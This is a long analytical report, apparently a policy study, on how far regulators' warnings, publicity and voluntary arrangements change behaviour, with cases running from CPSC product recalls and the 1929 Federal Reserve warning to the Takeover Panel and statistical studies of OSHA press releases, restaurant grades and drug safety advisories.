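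The television agreement did not end the fires either. In September 1973, after a report from Zenith, the CPSC warned owners of 12,000 Zenith sets made in the summer of 1972 of a possible fire hazard. Zenith agreed to repair the sets for free. The following year, the CPSC announced plans for a mandatory television standard.

According to the CPSC, mechanical failures in televisions, such as broken handles and unstable stands, sent about 12,000 people to hospital emergency rooms in 1973, while television fires sent about 100. The fires may well have deserved priority, since they could kill a whole family. But hearings that depended on press coverage were unlikely to draw much attention to hazards like weak handles.

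### The injury estimates

The National Commission estimated that incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans at home each year, permanently disabling 110,000 and killing 30,000. It said the annual cost might exceed $5.5 billion.

The National Commission drew on the federal National Health Survey and tried other sources, including insurance claims, consumer complaints and a survey of physicians. In one experiment, hospitals near Washington and Memphis used touch-tone telephones to report injuries to a central data bank. Elkind told the Senate that the telephone system had worked, but that the Commission had found no good, reliable source of data on product injuries.

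The words "connected with" made the total very broad. Hugh Ray, the commissioner from Sears, pointed out in a separate statement that stairs, floors, windows and doors ranked high among the items involved in the 20 million injuries. About a third of all accidents were falls. He warned against implying that new product standards could prevent a large share of the injuries, because too little was known about their causes. Sidney Margolius, the columnist, replied that manufacturers could make safer ladders, bicycles and even knives, and should not wait for more statistics.

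Elkind thought a comprehensive law would prevent between 10 and 20 per cent of the injuries and deaths, and settled on 15 per cent, or 3 million injuries and 4,500 deaths a year. He called this the best estimate available, but did not explain how it was made. The senators quoted the total numbers of injuries and deaths, although the preventable share was a better measure of what a law could achieve.

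### A voluntary standard that failed

Manufacturers mostly relied on voluntary safety standards, which trade associations and standards bodies wrote by consensus. The National Commission found that consensus "permits the least responsible segment of an industry to retard progress". Any company could also ignore the finished standard. Companies that wanted to adopt stricter standards together had to worry about antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

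Gas floor furnaces were a clear example. The burner sat below the floor and heated the room through a metal grate at floor level. The grates reached 300 to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, hot enough to burn a waffle pattern into the skin of a child who fell or crawled onto one. Greenberg puts the number of burned children at 300,000. The industry's standard for these furnaces allowed grates too hot to touch, and manufacturers had known of the danger for at least ten years before the hearings.

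A spokesman for the American Gas Association's laboratory said he did not believe there were any documented reports of accidents from excessive temperatures. He added that preventing burns to small children would mean limiting the metal to 120 degrees, which would leave a furnace unable to heat a room. The National Commission hired an engineering firm at short notice and for a modest fee, and the firm produced three designs that it considered both safe and effective.

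The spokesman assumed that the grate had to stay as it was. Manufacturers had little reason to question this, because a company that paid for a redesign would have to compete with cheaper furnaces that met the same standard. Nobody had systematically collected the injury reports, so the industry could also treat the lack of records as evidence of safety. The consultant's three designs show how little effort the industry had put into looking for alternatives, though they do not prove that companies could have sold furnaces built to those designs at a reasonable price.

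### From the report to the 1972 Act

The National Commission attached a draft law to its report, proposing an independent agency that could set compulsory standards, ban products, order recalls and seek fines. The Commission rejected government testing of every product before sale as unnecessary and far too expensive, so it did not ask for the kind of pre-market power that the FDA had over new drugs.

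The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing the day after it received the report, and its chairman, Warren Magnuson, had a bill ready. The House moved more slowly; a subcommittee heard evidence on 13 days between November 1971 and February 1972, according to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Consumer product safety act. Part 3* (1972). President Nixon signed the Consumer Product Safety Act on 27 October 1972, 28 months after the report.

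Most of the injuries happened to one person at a time in private homes, and no single disaster prompted the Act. The deaths of British railwaymen between goods wagons, which Parliament had put off dealing with in 1889, were similarly scattered. The hearings partly made up for the lack of a disaster by presenting many separate injuries as one national problem.

Smaller tragedies had already led to laws on single products. Magnuson told Elkind that the Flammable Fabrics Act followed the deaths of young women in highly flammable sweaters. Another law required refrigerators to open from the inside, and Mart (1969), a trade magazine, reported that the National Commission wanted Congress to extend it to freezers. The 1969 toy law drew directly on the National Commission's work. Elkind gave Congress seven pages of examples of dangerous but legal products, according to DocsTeach's *Hearings Subcommittee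 on Commerce and Finance about Toys*. Each law left other products uncovered, and Magnuson called the approach "hit and miss".

The consumer movement also helped prepare the way for the National Commission. After Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars, people wrote to Magnuson's committee about refrigerators, toys, lawnmowers and many other products. Lemov recalled that the staff did not know what to do with the letters, and that Magnuson and Pertschuk conceived the commission partly to create interest in product safety. Merchandising Week (1967) reported that the President's consumer adviser, Betty Furness, had cited 90,000 defective General Electric colour televisions when arguing for the commission.

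Even so, Lemov saw no "grassroots push" for the 1972 Act and credited it to congressional leaders. As an insider, he had reasons to stress their role, but the personal connections support his account. Pertschuk worked for the Senate committee while he served on the National Commission, and Lemov himself went to work for John Moss, the congressman who introduced the Commission's draft in the House. Unlike most advisory bodies, the Commission had members and staff who were in a position to turn its report into law.

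Some businesses wanted a federal regulator too. Ray reported that industry representatives generally favoured a government role, and he thought one set of federal rules would relieve companies of conflicting state and local codes. In August 1969 Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing organisation, informally polled more than 50 industry officials. They preferred a new independent agency to existing departments for 12 of 14 possible safety functions. The poll was about who should regulate, so it is weaker evidence that companies wanted regulation at all.

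### Limits on naming and on rules

The Act covered a wide range of consumer products and gave the CPSC most of the powers the National Commission had wanted. It excluded food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, among other things (Congress, *Public Law 92-573*, 1972). Companies had to tell the agency promptly about defects that could create a substantial hazard.

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limited what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) could tell the public. Before releasing information that would let people identify a manufacturer, the CPSC generally had to give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to comment. It also had to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information was accurate and its release fair. It could shorten the notice period if it found that public health and safety required this. In 1981 Congress set tighter limits on releasing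 defect reports that companies filed. A 2008 law cut the usual notice period to 15 days and let the agency release those reports when public health and safety required it.

There is a reasonable case for such limits, since a mistaken warning can ruin a small company before anyone corrects it. They may also make companies more willing to report defects. But they delay warnings about real hazards while owners go on using the product. *The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Felcher 2002) called the agency an accomplice in "corporate secret-keeping". The National Commission had named television makers without any such procedure, so in this respect the permanent regulator had less freedom to warn than its advisory predecessor.

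The 1981 amendments also told the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if the voluntary one would adequately reduce the risk and companies were likely to follow it. Congress returned to the system that the National Commission had called "patently inadequate", although the agency could still write a rule if a voluntary standard failed either test. Congress had some reason for the change, because the GAO had found in the 1970s that the CPSC was slow to set priorities for its standards and gave too little guidance to the outside groups that drafted them.

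The agency could take years to act under this system, as it did with table saws. An inventor developed a sensor that stops the blade when it touches flesh, leaving a small cut instead of an amputation. Greenberg says table saws caused about 67,000 injuries a year, including ten amputations a day. Supporters of a mandatory standard petitioned the CPSC in 2003, but the commissioners did not agree to take the first formal step towards one until October 2011. Manufacturers said a rule could quadruple the price of cheap saws. The agency put the extra cost at no more than $100, which could still nearly double the price of the cheapest ones.

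### The Peloton treadmill

Peloton began selling the Tread+ treadmill in September 2018. That December, according to Consumer Reports, the company began receiving reports of the machine pulling people or objects underneath it. The law required Peloton to tell the CPSC immediately, but it did not. On 3 March 2021 a six-year-old child died after being pulled under the rear of a Tread+. Peloton then filed a report. By that time, according to the CPSC, the company knew of more than 150 incidents.

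The CPSC asked Peloton to recall the treadmill, but the company refused. On 17 April the agency told people with small children or pets to stop using it. The CPSC's warning (2021) cited one death and dozens of incidents. It also included a finding that public health and safety required quick notice, which allowed the agency to shorten the usual wait under section 6(b). Peloton still resisted a recall. Consumer Reports withdrew its recommendation of the machine.

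On 5 May Peloton and the CPSC announced a recall of the Tread+. Peloton stopped selling it and offered owners a full refund, according to the CPSC's recall notice (2021). Front Office Sports put the number of machines at about 125,000. At the original price, the machines would have been worth more than $500 million.

Peloton's recall came 18 days after the warning. The agency's legal powers did not change in that time, and Peloton already knew about them when it refused a private request, so the warning probably explains much of the timing. It alerted parents to the danger, deprived the company of a valuable recommendation and made its refusal public.

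The CPSC's enforcement powers probably mattered too, although this episode can't show how much. To force a recall, the agency would have had to bring a formal case, which can take years. That was too slow to protect children that spring, but Peloton's lawyers had to consider the risk of a public case and heavy fines. A warning-only regulator could have published much the same notice, but the company might then have waited for the publicity to pass.

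The penalty depended entirely on the agency's legal powers. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay $19,065,000 for failing to report the hazard immediately and for distributing 38 of the treadmills after the recall, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay 19 Million Civil Penalty*. Boyle (2023) wrote in *Statement on Peloton's Agreement to Pay Major Civil Penalty* that the sum was close to the legal maximum. The penalty was less than 4 per cent of the combined original price of the recalled machines.

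The reporting duty could have done more good than either the warning or the penalty, because the agency could have acted before the child died. But companies will take such a duty seriously only if they expect to be punished for ignoring it. Peter Feldman, then one of the CPSC's four commissioners, complained that the agency had no coherent policy on penalties. *Peloton to Pay $19M for Recall Failures* quotes him comparing Peloton with Vornado Air, a repeat offender that had paid only $7.5 million in a similar case six months earlier.

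### The agency in 2026

Feldman has been the CPSC's acting chairman since January 2025. President Trump removed three other commissioners that May, including Mary Boyle, and in July the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the three challenged them in court. The National Commission had wanted commissioners to serve fixed terms and lose their posts only for cause, so that they could regulate without political pressure.

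The agency has about 460 employees and requested $135 million for the 2026 financial year. It can still set standards, seek recalls and impose penalties, and it must still prefer voluntary standards where they are adequate. CPSC's *2024 Report to the President and Congress* lists work on voluntary standards before work on compulsory ones, and recalls before litigation. In 2025 the agency postponed its annual hearing on priorities until late August, despite objections from the National Consumers League. Injured people and outside experts can use the hearing to suggest what the agency should work on.

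## Agency histories: finance and business

Product safety officials had to reach millions of households, while financial officials usually address a much smaller audience whose members depend on one another. A company that wants to sell shares needs bankers to handle the sale and often an exchange to list the shares. If the bankers and the exchange act on an official warning, the company may have to comply even if it disagrees, but only while it cannot raise money elsewhere.

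### The Capital Issues Committee

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Treasury needed Americans to put their savings into Liberty bonds to pay for the war. Stock and bond offerings for new companies and roads drew on the same savings, so Treasury Secretary William McAdoo asked anyone planning such offerings to submit them for review. He had the Federal Reserve Board form a Capital Issues Committee to examine them.

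Submitting offerings to the committee was voluntary, according to Markham (2016) in the magazine Financial History. Three members of the Board sat on the committee, private bankers advised it, and subcommittees in the twelve Federal Reserve districts helped with doubtful cases. The committee considered only whether an offering was compatible with the war effort, and took about four days on average. Its standards were strict, and it asked towns and companies to stop building churches, schools and non-essential factories.

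The Capital Issues Committee (1918) published its first results at the end of March. It had dealt with 157 issues worth about $300 million, most of which would refinance old debt. Of the $66.9 million in new money, it approved $46.3 million and disapproved $20.6 million, which was 30.7 per cent of the new money but only 7 per cent of everything submitted. Neither rate includes projects that people dropped without applying or that the district subcommittees persuaded them to postpone. The committee was still collecting figures on the postponements.

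The figures also don't show whether issuers obeyed. Markham describes compliance as widespread, and the committee had allies. The Philadelphia Stock Exchange resolved to list new issues only if the committee had approved them. The investment bankers' association and the American Bankers Association endorsed the committee, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Statement for the Press, March 9, 1918, by Capital Issues Committee* (1918). An advertising association discouraged advertisements that might interfere with the committee's work. Patriotism must have helped too, which few regulators can count on in peacetime.

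In April 1918 Congress gave the committee a basis in law. The Senate Finance Committee had described an earlier draft as conferring "licensing powers", but the final text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *War Finance Corporation* (1918), was weaker. If an issuer's new securities exceeded $100,000 in total, the committee could "investigate, pass upon, and determine" whether the issue was compatible with the national interest. No clause prohibited selling an issue that the committee had disapproved. Wilful violations of the Act carried a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and a cautious issuer may have thought that these penalties applied to defying the committee.

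Within months the committee learned that swindlers were persuading people to exchange their Liberty bonds for worthless securities. It began to look for fraud in the offerings it reviewed, but swindlers had little reason to submit theirs. They also had little need for a stock exchange or a reputable banker if they could sell directly to bondholders, so the arrangements that had restrained ordinary issuers probably restrained them much less.

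The committee suspended its work on 31 December 1918, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Capital Issues Committee* (1995). Announcing the suspension, the committee's chairman, Charles Hamlin, warned the public of "enormous losses" from fraudulent securities and urged Congress to stop the trade. The committee also reported that schools were opening to train salesmen in fraudulent promotion. Carter Glass, who had succeeded McAdoo, promised to ask for a law before the session ended, according to the Morning Oregonian's *U. S. Capital Issues Committee to Quit* (1918).

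Markham's claim that Congress ignored the request is slightly too strong. Landis, in *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, recalled that the committee's work had led to the introduction of the Taylor bill, which was essentially similar in outline to the 1933 Act. Another bill later passed the House but failed in the Senate. Landis had a reason to stress the 1933 Act's long history, since he was a federal trade commissioner defending it against the charge that Congress had written it in haste, but the bills did exist.

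The law that Hamlin wanted came more than fourteen years later. It required companies to register new securities with the federal government and disclose the facts about them. The Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *A Brief History of Securities Regulation* reports the usual view that the stock market crash of 1929 and the depression prompted the law. The committee had identified the problem and helped inspire a draft solution, but had not created enough pressure to get a law passed.

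### The Federal Reserve's warning of 1929

In the 1920s many people bought shares partly with borrowed money. The buyer paid a fraction of the price, called the margin, and the broker lent the rest, using the shares as security. The broker in turn borrowed from banks or others with spare cash, usually in the "call" market, where lenders could demand repayment at any time. If share prices fell, the broker asked the buyer for more cash or sold the shares, and these sales could push prices down further.

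Unlike a warning-only regulator, the Federal Reserve could raise the interest rate it charged banks and refuse to lend to a particular bank. But it had no authority over manufacturers that lent their spare cash to brokers.

The New York Reserve Bank wanted to raise its rate from 5 to 6 per cent. The Board in Washington refused and tried to restrict only brokers' loans, according to the economist Irving Fisher's *The stock market crash*. On 6 February 1929 the Board publicly warned about speculative credit, telling banks that they had no reasonable claim to borrow from the Federal Reserve to make speculative loans.

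Share prices fell at first. Time's *Federal Reserve v. Speculation* reported that the Board had scared Wall Street into selling "without taking any radical measures", but added that it was too early to declare the boom over. The New York Stock Exchange announced that it would not trade that Saturday, and a dispatch in the newspaper archive Papers Past connected the closure to the warning. According to the same dispatch, Treasury officials said the Board would take no immediate concrete action unless developments called for it. The officials seem to have wanted to prevent a panic, but their statement also let speculators know that they had little to fear for the moment.

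In late March the interest rate on call loans reached 20 per cent. Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, announced that his bank would lend to the market. He said its duty to avert a crisis outweighed any Federal Reserve warning. Mitchell was also a director of the New York Reserve Bank, and he kept that position.

Despite Mitchell's defiance, banks as a group lent less to brokers. The table uses figures, in billions of dollars, that the Federal Reserve later compiled.

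| Date | Brokers' loans from banks | Brokers' loans from other lenders | Other lenders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1927 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 41% |
| End of 1928 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 60% |
| 4 October 1929 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 78% |

Between the end of 1928 and October 1929, other lenders added about four dollars for every dollar that the banks withdrew. These lenders included corporations, wealthy individuals and foreign banks, and they often placed the money through a New York bank. A regulator that counted only the banks' response could have called the warning a success even though total lending rose by a third.

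Other lenders had already doubled their loans during 1928, so the warning did not start this shift. Before the warning, Time reported that corporations and individuals were withdrawing money from their bank accounts to lend it on the call market. They did so because brokers paid well. By discouraging the banks, the Board may have kept interest rates high enough to attract still more of this money, but demand for loans was so strong that other lenders would probably have come anyway.

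Fisher called these "bootleg" loans and thought the market's growing dependence on them made it unstable. The lenders had no lasting ties to the brokers and could withdraw their money at any time. By the end of 1929 they had withdrawn more than $4 billion, and the Federal Reserve had to help banks replace the credit.

A higher official interest rate might not have worked much better. The New York Reserve Bank finally got its 6 per cent rate in August 1929, and loans to brokers kept growing until October. Both measures acted on banks, while most of the new money came from elsewhere.

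Congress dealt with this gap after the crash. In the debate over the Securities Exchange Act, one official testified that strict margin rules would force people to sell shares and depress prices, according to *Securities Regulation*. Carter Glass, by then a senator, wanted to keep the Federal Reserve from getting "mixed up with stock market gambling". He partly succeeded. A new Securities and Exchange Commission took over policing the exchanges, but the Federal Reserve Board gained the power to limit how much anyone could borrow to buy listed shares.

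President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Act in June 1934. Under its basic starting standard, a broker could lend up to 55 per cent of a share's current price, so someone buying $1,000 of shares had to put up at least $450. The Board could later raise or lower the limit. With a few exceptions, brokers borrowing against listed shares also had to use banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System or had agreed to follow its rules, so a manufacturer with spare cash could no longer lend to them instead when banks were cautious.

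### The Bank of England and the fringe banks

The Bank of England supervised British banks for decades without a banking law requiring it to. Its one formal power came from a 1946 Act, which let it make recommendations to banks and, if the Treasury authorised it, turn them into directions. It never used that power. Instead, when a senior banker worried the Bank, it invited them in for a talk.

This worked because the main banks were few and had a lot to lose. The large clearing banks, which handled most of the country's cheques, fixed their interest rates by collective agreement. They could also legally conceal their true profits and reserves, according to the Bank of England's *Competition, innovation and regulation in British banking* (1983). A bank that benefited from these arrangements had good reasons to keep the Bank of England's approval, and it might one day need the Bank's help in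 a crisis. The Bank of England's *Supervision and central banking* reports its deputy governor's argument that the Bank's authority as a central bank was separate from any legal powers it had and added to them.

Other companies took deposits without being recognised as banks. In its history of the crisis, the Bank of England said its supervision rested on a "well-understood distinction" between recognised banks and other deposit-takers. The distinction may have been less clear to the public. From 1967 the Board of Trade could certify that a company was genuinely carrying on a banking business, which exempted it from the moneylending laws. A company with a certificate could look like a bank without accepting the Bank's supervision. According to the Bank of England's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions*, these certificates caused some of the confusion about who supervised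 whom.

Until 1971 the Bank also limited how much banks could lend. The limits probably helped lenders outside the club, since customers whose banks had reached their limits could borrow from them. In 1971 the authorities replaced the limits with a policy that encouraged competition. Smaller "fringe" banks borrowed heavily in the newly deregulated wholesale markets, where companies and banks lend one another large sums. They lent the money to property developers. Many of these banks failed when the property boom ended, according to the Bank of England's *The small bank failures of the early 1990s*.

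The rescue showed how much influence the Bank still had over the clearing banks. From December 1973 it persuaded them to join a "lifeboat" that lent to troubled fringe banks, many of which were their competitors. No law required the clearing banks to contribute, but they also feared that depositors' panic would spread to them. In 1974 they refused to go beyond about £1.2 billion, so the Bank had to carry the rest of the risk itself. Support reached almost £1.3 billion in 1975.

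After the crisis, the Bank informally extended its supervision to more deposit-takers. The Banking Act, which became law on 4 April 1979, gave this supervision a legal basis and covered nearly all deposit-takers, as Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, told Parliament (Hansard, *Secondary banking safeguards*). A company now needed the Bank's permission to take deposits from the public. The crisis had removed most of the opposition to a law, but Britain would have needed some legislation anyway, because a 1977 European directive required member states to license banks.

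The Act kept a version of the old distinction. Companies with a high reputation became "recognised banks", which the Bank continued to supervise fairly informally, while "licensed deposit-takers" faced closer control. In 1984 Johnson Matthey Bankers, a recognised bank, nearly collapsed because of bad loans, and the Bank had to rescue it. Its status had made it responsive to the Bank's requests, but did not ensure that the Bank knew what to ask for. Parliament abolished the two categories in 1987.

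### The Takeover Panel

The British Panel on Takeovers and Mergers turned informal influence into much more detailed rules than the Bank did. City of London institutions set it up in 1968, after several bitter takeover battles, to protect shareholders when one company bid for another. Its Code required bidders to treat shareholders equally, set time limits for bids, and stopped directors from blocking a bid without a shareholder vote. Neither the Panel nor the Code had legal force before 20 May 2006, according to Lawyers Weekly (2006).

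The Panel mostly settled problems by discussing them with the companies and their advisers during a bid. It could criticise anyone who broke the Code, privately or publicly. Its last resort was "cold-shouldering", in which other firms refused to deal with the offender, as Moneyterms' *Takeover Panel* explains. This was a serious threat because a bidder needed bankers and brokers to carry out a large takeover. Those advisers expected to work on many more bids, so they usually had more to lose from a quarrel with the Panel than to gain from any one client.

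The Panel rarely used this sanction. That suggests high compliance, but it could also mean that the Panel missed some breaches or preferred not to punish them. Claims about its success rest mainly on its reputation among people who worked with it.

Guinness's 1986 takeover of the drinks company Distillers is better evidence, because compliance was expensive. The Panel later found that someone acting with Guinness had bought Distillers shares at a higher price than Guinness had offered other shareholders. In 1989 it told Guinness to compensate those shareholders, which cost about £85 million. Guinness challenged the Panel's procedure in court, lost, and paid. The Panel's standing in the market was enough to make Guinness pay, but it needed government inspectors, who had legal powers to demand evidence, to uncover much of the scheme.

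Courts and regulators gave the Panel more support over time. In December 1986 the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions, but would normally let a bid continue and deal with any error afterwards. This made it harder for a company to delay a bid by suing. From 2001 the financial regulator also barred the firms it licensed from acting for people who would not follow the Code, so the threat of exclusion was now backed by legal duties.

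Parliament gave the Panel legal powers because of European law, and many people in the City would have preferred to do without them. EU governments reached political agreement on a takeovers directive in June 1999, apart from a dispute between Britain and Spain over Gibraltar. CMS Law-Now's *The Thirteenth Directive on Company Law, concerning takeover bids* (2000) warned that a legal basis could lead to more litigation and make the Panel's rulings slower and less flexible. The European Parliament rejected that version on a tied vote in 2001, but a later one came into force in 2004. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) give compliance with the directive as the reason for the change.

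The Panel could now order compensation and ask a court to enforce its rulings. Euromoney's *UK Takeover Panel confident about EU directive implementation* reported that the Panel's chairman, Peter Scott, expected its daily dealings with companies to be "largely unaffected". He seems to have been right about most companies, since the Panel went more than a decade without asking a court to enforce a ruling.

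The first such case involved Dave King, a businessman based in South Africa. In 2017 the Panel ruled that he had to bid for the parent company of Rangers, the Scottish football club, because he and his associates had together acquired more than 30 per cent of it. King refused, so the Panel took him to court and won, and he made the offer in 2019. Before 2006 the Panel could have done little more than threaten to exclude him from the London market, which was a weak threat to someone who did not make his living there.

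### The Bureau of Corporations

The US Bureau of Corporations, founded in 1903, had no comparable leverage over companies. It investigated large companies in many industries. It could demand documents and testimony but could not order a company to change. It reported to the President, who decided what to publish. Theodore Roosevelt had wanted such an agency because the government knew little about the huge companies, or "trusts", that had come to dominate American business.

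In the Bureau of Corporations' best-known investigation, its first commissioner, James Garfield, found that railroads in the Northeast and Midwest had secretly given Standard Oil discounted rates, which let it undercut its competitors. The railroads and the company denied any wrongdoing, according to a summary of *Letter from James Rudolph Garfield to Theodore Roosevelt* (Garfield, 1906). Roosevelt sent the report to Congress on 4 May 1906 with a message urging members to read it (The American Presidency Project, *Special Message*, 1906).

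Congress was then debating the Hepburn Act, which strengthened federal control over railroad rates. The Federal Trade Commission (2003) credits the Bureau with recommendations that became part of the Act. The Senate passed the bill two weeks after Roosevelt's message, but the House had passed its version in February, so the report influenced the contents of a bill that was already moving through Congress.

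The commission also credits the Bureau with helping the government prosecute Standard Oil. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the company. Publicity alone had not made Standard Oil admit wrongdoing. The Bureau's evidence mattered because prosecutors and courts could use it.

The Bureau's earlier investigation of the large meatpacking companies had hurt the same prosecutors' case. In March 1906 a federal judge ruled that the government could not prosecute the individual packers, because they had given the Bureau information under compulsion. Congress narrowed this immunity a few months later. An investigator that can compel evidence may therefore damage a later prosecution unless the law settles in advance how prosecutors may use that evidence.

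US Steel and International Harvester willingly opened their books to the Bureau on the understanding that they could correct problems before the government sued. This resembled the Bank of England's private talks, but it depended on Roosevelt's goodwill. The administration of his successor, William Howard Taft, brought antitrust suits against both companies. After that, companies had less reason to confide in the Bureau, since a new president might ignore such an understanding.

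The 1911 Standard Oil decision also led indirectly to the Bureau's replacement. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust law prohibited only unreasonable restraints on trade, which left judges wide discretion. Two years later a Senate committee proposed clearer rules and a new commission to administer and enforce them, according to *A Brief History*. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, which absorbed the Bureau and could order companies to stop unfair methods of competition. If a company disobeyed, the commission had to ask a court to enforce the order. The change came from an argument about who should interpret the law, and no disaster preceded it.

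### Clubs, outsiders and substitutes

Persuasion is easier when there are few firms, because officials can talk to all of them and each can see what the others are doing. But it matters more whether a firm needs the others' cooperation. A bidder that ignored the Takeover Panel risked losing the advisers it needed to complete its bid. British railway companies also knew one another well, yet the Great Northern of Ireland could ignore the inspectors and still sell tickets.

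Firms that don't comply with a regulator's warnings are a problem even if they are few at first, because ignoring the warnings can become more profitable when other firms follow them. When cautious banks lend less, borrowers offer better terms to anyone who will replace them. Makers of safer floor furnaces would have faced a milder version of this problem. Lenders can move money much faster than manufacturers can move factories, so other lenders can replace the cautious banks within weeks.

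A regulator can learn about activity by firms outside its reach only if it measures the whole activity. The Federal Reserve could see loans from outside lenders because New York banks handled many of them and reported the totals. The Bank of England had a harder task with deposit-takers that did not report to it. In both cases, knowing more about the outsiders would have helped officials see the danger, but would not have given them anything to offer those firms or withhold from them.

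Clubs also have drawbacks that don't show up in compliance figures. The clearing banks were willing to listen to the Bank of England partly because a cartel limited competition for their customers. When the authorities tried to get those customers a better deal in 1971, they also weakened the arrangement that had made informal supervision work. Extending legal supervision to the newcomers at the same time might have avoided some of the damage, but the Bank had little desire for a statute while its old methods still seemed to work.

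## Statistical studies of warnings, publicity and voluntary programmes

The figures for brokers' loans in 1929 show what lenders did after the Federal Reserve's warning, but not what they would have done without it. Most of the historical cases have the same gap. Several modern studies address it by comparing people who received a warning with similar people who did not, or by projecting an earlier trend forward and measuring how far the actual results departed from it. These studies cover workplaces, restaurants, medicines and chemical plants, and nearly all the regulators involved could do more than warn.

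### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers who break safety rules. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who headed the agency until 2017, called this "regulation by shaming".

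OSHA did not announce the threshold publicly, which made it useful for research. An employer with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but the first was more likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to estimate how publicity about one workplace affected others nearby.

In a 2017 working paper, Johnson took inspections with penalties close to the threshold for issuing a press release, then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. They found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection near sites just over the threshold than near sites just under it. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer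 violations per inspection for each actual press release, a 73 per cent fall from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36.

The effect was about 36 per cent within 10 kilometres and 30 per cent within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Workplaces in other sectors did not change. Serious accidents also seem to have become rarer, but there were few of them, so that estimate is much less precise.

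Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubted the result because so many things affect safety. Johnson's checks address much of this objection. The effect disappeared when he tried false thresholds, and before 2009 it appeared only in the two regions that already used the $40,000 rule.

Johnson also calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reports the figures behind this estimate. Over three years, OSHA made about 311 inspections of similar workplaces within 50 kilometres of a publicised site, and violations there fell by about 30 per cent. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 per cent. These figures give 194 inspections (311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48), so Johnson presumably used less rounded ones to reach 210.

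The estimate in the 2017 version was 40 or more, because it counted only the 20 or so inspections within five kilometres. The benchmark also leaves out any effect that an ordinary inspection has on neighbouring workplaces. If managers also hear about those inspections, fewer than 210 of them could match the effect of a press release.

Only workplaces in areas with strong unions improved. Johnson concluded that employers feared how their workers would respond to the news, for example by demanding safer conditions or leaving. Customers may have mattered too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of Starbucks, which dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

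Employers might instead have read the releases as a sign that inspectors were cracking down on particular faults. Johnson tested this by separating the kinds of violation described in each release from all the others. The others fell at least as much, which counts against that explanation. However, sites on both sides of the threshold had received large fines, and every release reported one, so the study measures what publicity adds to a fine.

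Other evidence suggests that the fine matters. Johnson cites work by Shimshack and Ward (2005), which found that inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced violations across a whole state when they led to a fine, but had no detectable effect otherwise. A body that cannot issue fines should probably expect its press releases to produce less than a 73 per cent fall, though the union result gives some reason to expect they would have an effect.

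The policy also covered only the worst cases, since about 1 per cent of inspections ended with penalties above the threshold. Foulke pointed out that an employer with a hundred smaller faults might never appear in a release. The first Trump administration discontinued the policy.

### Restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene, which restaurants displayed to customers. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. For years this was one of the best-known results in favour of compulsory disclosure.

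*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, challenged the finding that restaurant grading in Los Angeles reduced hospital admissions. Before grading began, southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, so admissions there were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The three researchers applied the same method to other southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

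The rise in inspection scores is weak evidence on its own, because inspectors decide the scores and may hesitate to deny a restaurant an A over a point or two. Grading may still have made some kitchens cleaner, but the fall in admissions is no longer evidence of that. The original study attributed the end of an outbreak to the grading policy, even though it had a comparison group and a sensible design.

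### Warnings about medicines

Drug regulators often warn doctors about medicines already on sale, and prescription records soon show whether doctors have changed what they prescribe. In *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK*, Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020) pooled and reanalysed data from 40 studies of 25 British regulatory announcements, comparing prescribing in the 12 months after each announcement with the earlier trend.

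| What the regulator did | Average change in prescribing |
|---|---|
| Announced that the drug was coming off the market | −78% |
| Restricted or changed its approved uses | −34% |
| Told doctors to be aware of a risk | −11% |

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing advice with an order, and the order had about seven times the effect of advice. But regulators withdraw the drugs that worry them most, and doctors might have cut back more on those drugs than on others even if the regulator had only advised it. The form of the message also mattered. Prescribing fell by 47 per cent after letters sent directly to health professionals, but by 13 per cent after articles in a drug bulletin.

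Even 11 per cent may be too high for an ordinary warning. Weatherburn and colleagues had to rely on published studies, many of them about the same four classes of drug, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking result. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues instead chose 24 warnings from four countries by fixed criteria (*Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, 2022). They compared drug use after each warning with use in a country that had not issued it or, where they found no suitable country, with use in an earlier period.

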